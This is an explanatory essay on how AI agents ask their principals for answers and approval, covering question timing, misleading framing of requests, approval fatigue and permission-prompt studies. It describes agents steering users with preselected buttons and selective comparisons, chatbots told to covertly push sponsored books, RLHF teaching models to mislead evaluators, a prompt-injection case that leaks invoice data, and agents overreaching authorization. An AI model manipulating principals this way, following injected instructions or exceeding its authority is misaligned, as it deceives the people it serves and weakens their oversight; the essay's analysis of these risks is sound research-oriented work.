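An agent usually keeps working while it waits, and some of that work may turn out to be useless. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how the value of an answer changes over the course of a task. The researchers, at PricewaterhouseCoopers, took 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information partway through, in a casual remark from the user beginning "By the way". The remark came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on how well a model notices that it needs an answer.

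The missing information could be the goal (such as which file format to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (such as which dates to include) or background context. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks that use software tools and on repairs to real code.

| Task and missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
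|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Tools, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Code, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Code, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. In one of these tasks, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the models chose another format. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions and start again.

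According to the paper's abstract, an answer of any kind does more harm than good after the halfway point, but the paper's own figures contradict this. On code repair, agents did 12 to 25 percentage points better with an answer 90% of the way through than with no answer. On the tool tasks, late information about inputs did worse than none, at 25% compared with 33%, but this comes from only 28 pairings of a task and a model. Late information about goals made practically no difference. The samples are small throughout, which is probably why some agents did better with a late answer than with complete instructions. The code results also vary less with the timing of the answer than they should, because some of those tasks normally take a single action, so answers meant for five different points all arrived at the same moment.

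The researchers explain the decline with a simple bound. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information, and the agent can't undo them, then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

A misunderstood goal affects nearly every action from the beginning, while an input affects only the steps that use it. So if the office manager wanted a comparison of chairs and not an order, the agent should find that out before it does anything else. The question of whether to buy A or B can wait longer. Until the agent places the order, the answer keeps nearly all of its value, and a delay wastes only the work done on the wrong chair. If the sale is final, the answer loses most of its value once the order is placed.

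Models don't seem to time their questions this way. In 300 further sessions on office tasks in a simulated company, agents could ask questions and were warned in the prompt that critical information might be missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude asked late by the standard of the tool tasks. But agents succeeded so rarely on the office tasks, even with complete instructions, that the timing of an answer about the goal had no measurable effect. It's therefore unclear how much these delays hurt their results. Newer models have since replaced all three.

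### Search again, or ask?

Before it interrupts anyone, an agent can look for the answer in old orders or emails. If the search fails, it can't tell whether it overlooked the answer or the answer isn't there. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

Here p is the probability that the answer is on record, and α is the probability that a single search finds it if it is on record. With p at 50% and α at 80%, the first search has a 40% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 13% chance, and after two, only 3%, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not on record.

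Suppose a search costs 1 euro in computing and a question to the office manager costs 10. Before subtracting its own cost, the first search saves 4 euros on average, and a second search, if the first fails, saves 1.33, so both are worth doing. A third would save only about 30 cents, so the agent should ask after two failures. This plan costs 6.80 euros on average, compared with 10 for asking straight away. Asking after one failure would cost an average of 7 euros, only 20 cents more than the plan.

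The agent doesn't have to stop searching once it has asked. It can send the question, keep looking while the office manager is busy, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with nothing else to do should go on searching in this way as long as

q(k)(η + w/a) > c,

where c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the time she spends answering, w the cost of each period of delay, and a the chance that she is available in any one period. The wait for her averages 1/a periods, so the less available she is, the longer the agent should keep looking.

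It might seem that an agent with other work to do should put off its question, since it has something useful to get on with. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. If all that remains is to choose the model, the agent loses time while it waits, so a promising search should come first. If it also has to compare delivery costs, it can ask immediately and do the comparison while it waits, whereas a search would delay the comparison. In one of their examples, a single unit of such work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent is behaving optimally both times. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time. (The result assumes that an agent can't search and work at once. One that can run both side by side has less reason to ask early.)

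### Several agents, one person

People increasingly run several agents at once, and answering one agent's question then delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone, such as its urgency, always gives the right order for answering the questions.

In their counterexample, three agents are handling office purchases, and each lacks one specification it can't continue without. A search takes almost no effort and immediately shows whether the answer is on record. The office manager can answer one question per hour.

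| Purchase | Cost of each hour's delay | Chance the answer is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 4 euros | 75% |
| Lamps | 1 euro | 10% |
| Plants | 0.50 euros | 0% |

If only the questions about the chairs and lamps are waiting, she should answer the one about the chairs first, for an average total cost of 6.10 euros instead of 6.14. If a question about the plants is also waiting, she should start with the lamps, which costs 7.36 euros instead of 7.65. While she answers that question, the agent buying the chairs will probably find its own answer, so she can go straight on to the plants. If she started with the chairs, she would probably have to answer both of the other questions afterwards. The chairs and lamps are the same in both cases, so no score calculated for each purchase separately can produce both orders.

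Calculating the best plan for all the agents together quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the exact cost of each task alone, Vᵢ, and of each pair that shares the person, Vᵢⱼ. The difference,

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ,

is the price of sharing her. If she is available half the time and two tasks can only proceed with her answers, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average. At 1 euro per period, the price is 2 euros. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy adds up the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all the pairs to estimate the future cost of any situation. In each period, it then picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest immediate and estimated future cost.

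In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan, and 1.87% more in the worst case. It saved an average of 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 31% with asking in random order, and 29% with searching once before asking. Most of that saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each task. A policy that did this but ignored the queue cost only about 1% more than the pairwise policy. The pairwise prices matter more when many agents share one person. In further simulations, their average saving over the simpler policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

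Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on AI agents that had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers who could deliver in time, without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one. Its largest advantage over the simpler policy was 11.2%, when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive. But each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and this saving varied so much between them (a standard deviation of 27 points) that the average alone is weak evidence. A script played the person, and the agents never made a mistake, so the experiment tested coordination, not the agents' judgment.

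The method assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the designer knows the probabilities. Wrong estimates raised the average gap to the best plan from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the worst case reached 10%. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, ignoring the queue worked better. The agents also never act on a guess, although guessing may well be the chair agent's best choice with free returns.

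### When nobody answers

A question can also go unanswered because the principal is on a plane or never saw it. The Friday proxies in the Electric Elves project faced this problem daily, and neither waiting indefinitely nor a five-minute limit had solved it. Users took on average about five minutes to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation, so no single time limit could suit all three.

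Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with a planned sequence of steps. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for the agent deciding itself, and D for an action that buys time, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. The old rule, H(5)A, was to ask, wait five minutes, then decide. That works well when Friday's decision would be about as good as the user's, but badly when the user's would be much better. In HDA, Friday asks, postpones the meeting if nobody replies, and decides only if there is still no answer. A sequence can also pass the decision to somebody else.

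The agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the human's better judgment. If each minute of delay does the same harm and a reply is always equally likely in the next minute, an agent that was right to ask should wait forever, because its situation never changes. But for Friday, delay became more and more harmful as people gathered in the meeting room, so most of its sequences ended with Friday deciding.

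Buying time helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Suppose the 40 chairs are a final sale, the offer ends today, and getting them elsewhere would cost 200 euros more. The agent can again buy a two-day hold for 20 euros. If the office manager has a 70% chance of replying in that time, the hold saves 140 euros on average. If she is on a long holiday and the chance is 5%, it saves only 10, which is less than its price. If she is almost certain to reply this afternoon, the agent doesn't need the hold.

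Delays can also pile up. One early Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it followed a learned rule without planning ahead. Scerri and colleagues therefore had Friday plan with a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. The system ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of decisions. Scerri and colleagues describe these as consistently sensible, though they were judging their own assistants. They also let users forbid particular actions, even if the system calculated that those actions were best.

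While the office manager hasn't answered about the chairs, the agent can wait, if delay does little harm, or carry on with work that her answer won't affect, such as getting delivery quotes for both models. When time runs out, it can order model A on terms that let her undo the purchase, or it can let the offer lapse. If the agent is 80% confident in model A, ordering loses 6 euros on average with free returns, 60 with the restocking fee and 800 if the sale is final. Losing the offer costs 200 euros, so the agent should order in the first two cases and let the offer lapse in the third.

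This holds only within the agent's authority. If the office manager has told the agent to ask before every final sale, her silence isn't approval, and the agent must let the offer lapse even if that costs her more than 800 euros. Delay can also be a negotiating tactic when the other side is waiting for an answer.

### Asking one at a time or all together

If the agent has five questions, it can send them as they arise or save them up for one message. Each question takes 4 euros' worth of the office manager's time to answer, and breaking her concentration costs 12 euros. Five separate questions cost 80 euros if each one breaks her concentration and 20 if she is free each time, while a single message that interrupts her costs 32. Saving them up is therefore most useful when the agent can't tell whether she is free, or when she seldom is.

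Holding a question back is worthwhile if the delay costs less than the interruption it avoids. If waiting until the afternoon delays the order by three hours at 1 euro an hour, the delay costs 3 euros and may avoid an interruption that costs 12. A question about the goal usually shouldn't wait for the others, because the agent may be doing useless work while it waits.

Batching also wastes questions when one answer would make others unnecessary. If the agent asks which model she wants, and also which colour and armrests she would like on model A, her last two answers are useless if she chooses model B. The agent should ask only about the model and save the details for a second message, unless she is about to leave for the day.

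None of these experiments compared batches of questions with single questions. Mark and colleagues interrupted people at one fixed rate, and Wang and colleagues let the person answer only one question per period. Wang and colleagues note that people often check on their agents in sessions and answer several questions at once, and suggest that agents have their questions ready when a session begins.

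## How the wording of a request shapes the decision

When the office manager reads the agent's question, she sees only what the agent has put in it. Suppose 40 chairs of model A cost 7,600 euros and the sale is final, while 40 of model B cost 7,000 euros with free returns for 14 days. Both prices hold until Friday, three days away, and the agent is 80% sure that she wants A. It could send her a short request:

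> I've found 40 model A chairs for 7,600 euros, which leaves you 400 euros under budget. The offer ends soon, and I'm confident they're right for the office. Approve (preselected) or cancel?

Or it could send her a full one:

> Which chairs should I order?
> - 40 of model B for 7,000 euros, with free returns for 14 days
> - 40 of model A for 7,600 euros, with no returns
> - Neither for now (both prices hold until Friday at 5 p.m.)
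>
> I think you want A, because it matches the chairs in your meeting room, but I'm only about 80% sure. The main reason not to choose A is that you couldn't return it.

Both requests describe the same situation, and nothing in the short one is strictly false. But the short one offers only a choice between model A and nothing, with approval preselected. It compares A's price with the budget, which looks like a saving, instead of with model B's price, which would show that A costs 600 euros more. It replaces three days with "soon" and 80% with "confident", and it leaves out model B and the return terms. Even in the full request, the agent had to put one model first, and it chose the cheaper one.

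### The right to refuse and the power to decide

The office manager can refuse either request, but she may not be the one who makes the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who hasn't studied the options does best to accept her subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that the proposal is better than doing nothing.

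Suppose the agent always proposes the order that best suits its own goals, and that this order is also best for its principal in 80% of cases. If she studies the options herself 10% of the time and approves the rest unexamined, the agent in effect decides 90% of the orders, even though she has the final say on all of them. She gets her best order in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases. If the seller pays the agent's developer a commission, and the agent's preferred order is then best for her in only 50% of cases, that figure drops to 55%.

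Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates more real authority. They see this as partly good, because real authority also encourages initiative. But an AI agent can create urgency by writing "soon" in its request, while an employee usually has to wait for an urgent situation to arise.

Even a principal with all the information can lose out if the agent alone chooses what to propose. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this power in public budgeting, where an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept it or fall back on the status quo. Suppose the office manager would ideally spend 5,000 euros and likes a plan less the further its cost is from that figure, in either direction. If refusing means repairing the old chairs for 3,000 euros, she will approve any purchase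 up to 7,000. If it means a rougher repair for 2,000, she will approve up to 8,000. An agent that gains from higher spending can therefore get a more expensive purchase approved when her fallback is worse.

It loses this power once she can reply, "Find me something for about 5,000." But some designs make such a reply difficult. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and finds that some offer a fixed list of answers such as "always", "once" and "never", much like the permission screens on a phone. These answers let a principal control how often the agent does something, but she can't choose a different action.

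### How an honest report can mislead

Selective information can influence even a perfectly rational reader who knows what the writer is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to put before a judge. The numbers in that example apply equally to an agent's proposals.

Suppose 30 of every 100 orders the agent proposes are good, and the principal approves an order if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the agent tells her nothing, she refuses all 100. If it tells her everything, she approves 30. Now suppose the agent runs a check that every good order passes and that a bad order passes with probability x, and always reports the result honestly. An order that passes is good with probability

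30 / (30 + 70x).

This is at least 50% if x is at most 3/7. When x is exactly 3/7, the 30 good orders and 30 of the bad ones pass, and she approves all 60.

She knows that only 30 of the 100 orders are good, but she approves 60 because each order that passes the check has an even chance of being good. She approves the 30 good orders and refuses 40 bad ones, so she is right 70 times out of 100. She would be right just as often if she refused every order without reading it, so the check doesn't make her more accurate. An agent could produce a check like this without lying, for example by comparing each order with the budget and the delivery date but never looking at the return terms.

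A stricter principal is harder to exploit. If a share p of the orders is good and she approves an order only when she is at least t sure it is good, the agent can get at most p/t of the orders approved. When p is 30%, raising t from 50% to 90% lowers that maximum from 60% to 33%.

The model assumes that the agent can't distort or hide a result. A real agent might run five checks and report only the one that the order passed. A principal who took every such report at face value could end up approving all 100 orders.

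### Defaults, wording and deadlines

These models describe ideally rational readers, but real people also react to features of a request that carry no information. Of these features, researchers have studied defaults the most.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that each compared an opt-in choice with an opt-out one. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. The effect varied widely, with 46 results clearly positive, ten inconclusive and two clearly negative. Defaults had more influence when the choice was a consumer one and when people took the default as a recommendation. A button that an assistant has preselected on the principal's behalf fits both descriptions, so she may well be more inclined to accept it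 than a default on an ordinary web form.

A deadline can strengthen the effect of a default. In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White and colleagues found across four experiments and a meta-analysis that defaults favouring action had a larger effect when people had little time to decide, and a trivial effect or none when they had more. So the word "soon" and the preselected button in the short request probably influence the decision more together than either would alone.

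Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) reports the best-known experiment on gain and loss wording. Students chose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. The gap is probably smaller for purchases such as office chairs, which few people feel as strongly about.

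Order seems to matter less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 e-book readers each pick a book, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot simply listed the sponsored books first, readers chose one 26.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

### Confidence and explanations

An agent's stated doubt can make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. An agent that is 80% sure but says it is "confident" deprives its principal of this warning.

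Explanations are less reliable. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later experiments, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce this overreliance if they make the answer easier to check. For example, "It matches the chairs in your meeting room" is a useful explanation because the office manager can walk over and look.

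Reviewing an agent's work is harder than checking a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, with 12 people in each, of a Microsoft system that operates a web browser. The last study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the original display. In the earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

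A tidy account of how the agent reached its choice doesn't guarantee that the choice is right, which is a problem for any request that relies on one. The agent may have compared six shops and read 200 reviews and still have picked the wrong chair.

### Steering on purpose and steering learned from approval

Someone can instruct an agent to steer its user. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% took one. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still did, a difference that could be due to chance. When they told the chatbots to hide their intent as well, 40.7% of people took a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

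The chatbots did this partly by underselling the other books. They were most successful in conversations where they described the unsponsored books flatly or added caveats to them. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose these tactics themselves. An agent that never mentions model B is an extreme case of the same approach.

Choosing an e-book is a small commitment, and the people whom the chatbots had steered were about as likely as others to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. Some may have liked the book they got. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. In both experiments the models had been asked to persuade, so the results are only indirect evidence about an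 agent that asks its principal for approval.

An agent can also learn to steer its principal's decisions without it or its developer intending to mislead anyone. Suppose the developer trains the agent by counting every approval as a success. If requests with "soon" are approved 60% of the time and those with "by Friday" 50%, training will favour "soon", even if every additional approval is a mistake.

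*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on human feedback can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The experiments used answers to questions rather than requests for approval, and the people judging them had limited time. They accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained than before, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

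Steering that comes from hidden sales instructions needs different safeguards from steering that an agent learns from approvals. A company can forbid hidden sales instructions, and an auditor can look for them. If an agent has learned from people's approvals how to word its requests, an auditor may find nothing suspicious in its instructions and will have to check which orders people approved and how those orders turned out.

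### What people approve when an agent asks

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The user allows emails to the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last request can't spot the problem.

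Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting a request, with 20 people in each group:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
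| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better seems to have helped too. After adjustment, the last two groups differed by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

If the office manager missed wrong chair orders at these rates, the consequence view would save her an average of 18.50 euros per request for 17 seconds of extra reading. This assumes a 300-euro restocking fee and an agent that is 80% sure. Wrong orders would then still cost her an average of 33 euros per request with the short description and 14.50 euros with the consequence view.

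The benefit is less obvious when unsafe requests are rare. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, people would refuse about 19 more harmless requests for each unsafe approval that the consequence view prevented. This estimate assumes that the drop from 91.7% to 85.8%, which comes from seven decisions out of 120, is real. The trade would be good for final sales but poor for orders with free returns.

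*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also found that people often approve actions they shouldn't. In this 2026 experiment, one group decided on an agent's actions as they came up and approved 96 of the 238 that overreached (40.3%). A second group, which had first written its own rules for the agent, approved 133 of 199 (66.8%). The second group saw only the actions its rules had left open, so its higher approval rate doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

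Neither experiment varied the default, the gain or loss wording, or the stated urgency. Designers have to rely on research in other areas, such as retirement savings and hypothetical epidemics, for guidance on these choices.

### Writing a better request

A program, rather than the agent, should fill in the model, quantity, total price, seller, delivery date and return terms directly from the order about to be sent. This also makes it easier to tie the principal's approval to those exact terms. In one of the tests by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. A field filled in from the cart itself would have shown the right number. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, replacing the short description with exact details lowered unsafe approvals by about 12 percentage points,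 though each group had only 20 people.

A request for approval should quote the principal's instruction word for word, so that she can compare the proposed action with what she asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the agent had permission.

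The request should also contain the strongest reason to refuse, which for model A is that she can't return it. The consequence statement that Hossain and colleagues tested has a similar purpose. It connects the raw invoice rows to the file the agent wants to send, and leaves the reviewer to judge whether that breaks the instruction. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe actions with the statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

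An agent that benefits from approval shouldn't write the objection included in its own request, because it could choose a weak one. In a request to order chairs, for example, it could object that they will arrive on a Thursday. A separate program or a second model could write the objection instead and link to the evidence. But the principal would then have to trust that program or model too, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when such a statement is wrong.

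She also needs a real alternative. This claim rests mainly on the theory of proposal power, since none of these experiments added or removed an alternative. Having an alternative is not enough, though. Everyone in the book experiment could choose an unsponsored book, but most people still took a sponsored one when the chatbot pushed it. The request should therefore describe model B using the same fields as model A, in about as much detail. An agent could still get around this by offering a terrible chair as the alternative, so it should offer the best option that differs from its recommendation in some way she might care about, such as price or return terms.

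For important purchases, the agent should leave every answer unselected. The 27-point figure from the meta-analysis is the gap between two opposite defaults, and Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded studies that compared a default only with a forced choice. Removing a preselected "approve" may therefore change fewer decisions than that figure suggests, but it adds only one click for the principal.

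A stronger version of the request has the principal choose before she sees the delegate's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. These reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs lowest, so a company that picks its design by user satisfaction would probably reject the one that works best.

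### Recommendations that save effort

One could reasonably object that every request frames the decision. One option has to come first, and an order that is 80% likely to be right can also be described as 20% likely to be wrong. Listing everything to avoid this makes more work for reviewers. In the approval experiment, they took more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description, and rated their workload at 44 out of 100 instead of 27.

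A recommendation also contains information. If the agent has spent an hour comparing chairs and doesn't say which it prefers, the office manager has to repeat some of that work or choose knowing less than the agent does. She delegated the task to avoid this. An honest "I think you want A" saves her effort, and the agent can say it while still telling her about B and the return terms.

Designers can reduce the remaining framing effects by having the program shuffle the options, so that no model or seller always comes first. A company with many users can also test two wordings of the same proposal, sending "400 euros under budget" to half of them and "600 euros more than model B" to the rest. If approval rates differ a lot, the wording is affecting some users' decisions, and the company should show both comparisons.

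How much detail a request needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the shop takes chairs back for free, a one-line recommendation is enough, and the agent may not need to ask at all. If the sale is final, the office manager should see the return terms and model B next to the recommendation, and choose an answer herself.

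## How many approval requests a person can review with care

A well-worded request helps the office manager judge an order, but if the agent sends her a hundred requests in a day, she will probably stop reading them closely. Researchers call this approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, for example before deleting a file or installing a program.

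Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test with the company's own coding agent. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (The dangerous command never ran.)

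The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a setting in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

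In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the prompts were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more telling. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than harmful, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

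Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

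### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. Someone working on their own code would probably review requests more carefully, and would know better which files matter.

The decline from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

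A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives that figure for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode may be a step back for someone who checks every action carefully.

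Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about people's own projects. It followed 400 people on GitHub, a site for sharing code, who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. They approved 30.1% of these changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

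Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but still inspect as closely. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, which weakens their argument, and they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

### Why people miss the bad request

Repetition dulls attention. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. The drop was smaller for warnings whose appearance changed, which suggests designers could slow habituation by varying how a prompt looks.

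Doctors and nurses have a similar problem with software that warns them about prescriptions and overdue tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats, but a heavy workload by itself made no clear difference. If the same is true of approval requests, removing unnecessary ones would help the person reviewing them more than reducing their other work.

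People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because people who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

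Experiments with agents fit this pattern. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and people stopped 45% to 76% of the unsafe ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 7 of 18 actions overreached, and people who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and stopped 14% of these commands. The three experiments differ in many other ways, such as session length and whether people saw plain descriptions or technical commands, so rarity is only one possible reason why the rates differ.

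In the permission-policy experiment, an automatic reviewer stopped about 54% of the overreaching actions, slightly fewer than the human reviewers did.

An alert reviewer can also miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but none of their checks produced the one piece of evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Sometimes the request makes a useful check impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a prompt to run a script shows the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files.

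Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop people from approving requests without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). Heavier users may hear of more incidents, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

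Over months, reviewers may also lose the skill that approval depends on. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation to AI agents. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. An office manager who hasn't bought furniture herself for three years may no longer notice an unusual return clause. Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorize a series of actions that is still under way. Their paper contains no experiment, though, and much of the evidence it cites for lost skills comes from other kinds of AI use.

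### Ten requests or a hundred

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and one of them is an unauthorized commitment. If the office manager reviews all 100 and the bad one comes late, she catches it 5% of the time, going by Anthropic's figures. Now suppose a program ranks the actions by risk and shows her only the top ten, which include the bad one 70% of the time. She is still fresh, so she catches it in

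0.70 × 17% ≈ 12%

of cases. She reads a tenth as many requests and catches more than twice as many bad ones.

That comparison overstates the shorter list's advantage, because the 5% applies only after 50 prompts. If the bad action is equally likely at any point, and she catches 17% in the first half of the day and 5% in the second, reviewing everything catches 11%. Her rate probably starts to fall before the fiftieth prompt, so the true figure would be between 5% and 11%. It is safer to conclude that the shorter list protects her about as well or better, with a tenth of the effort.

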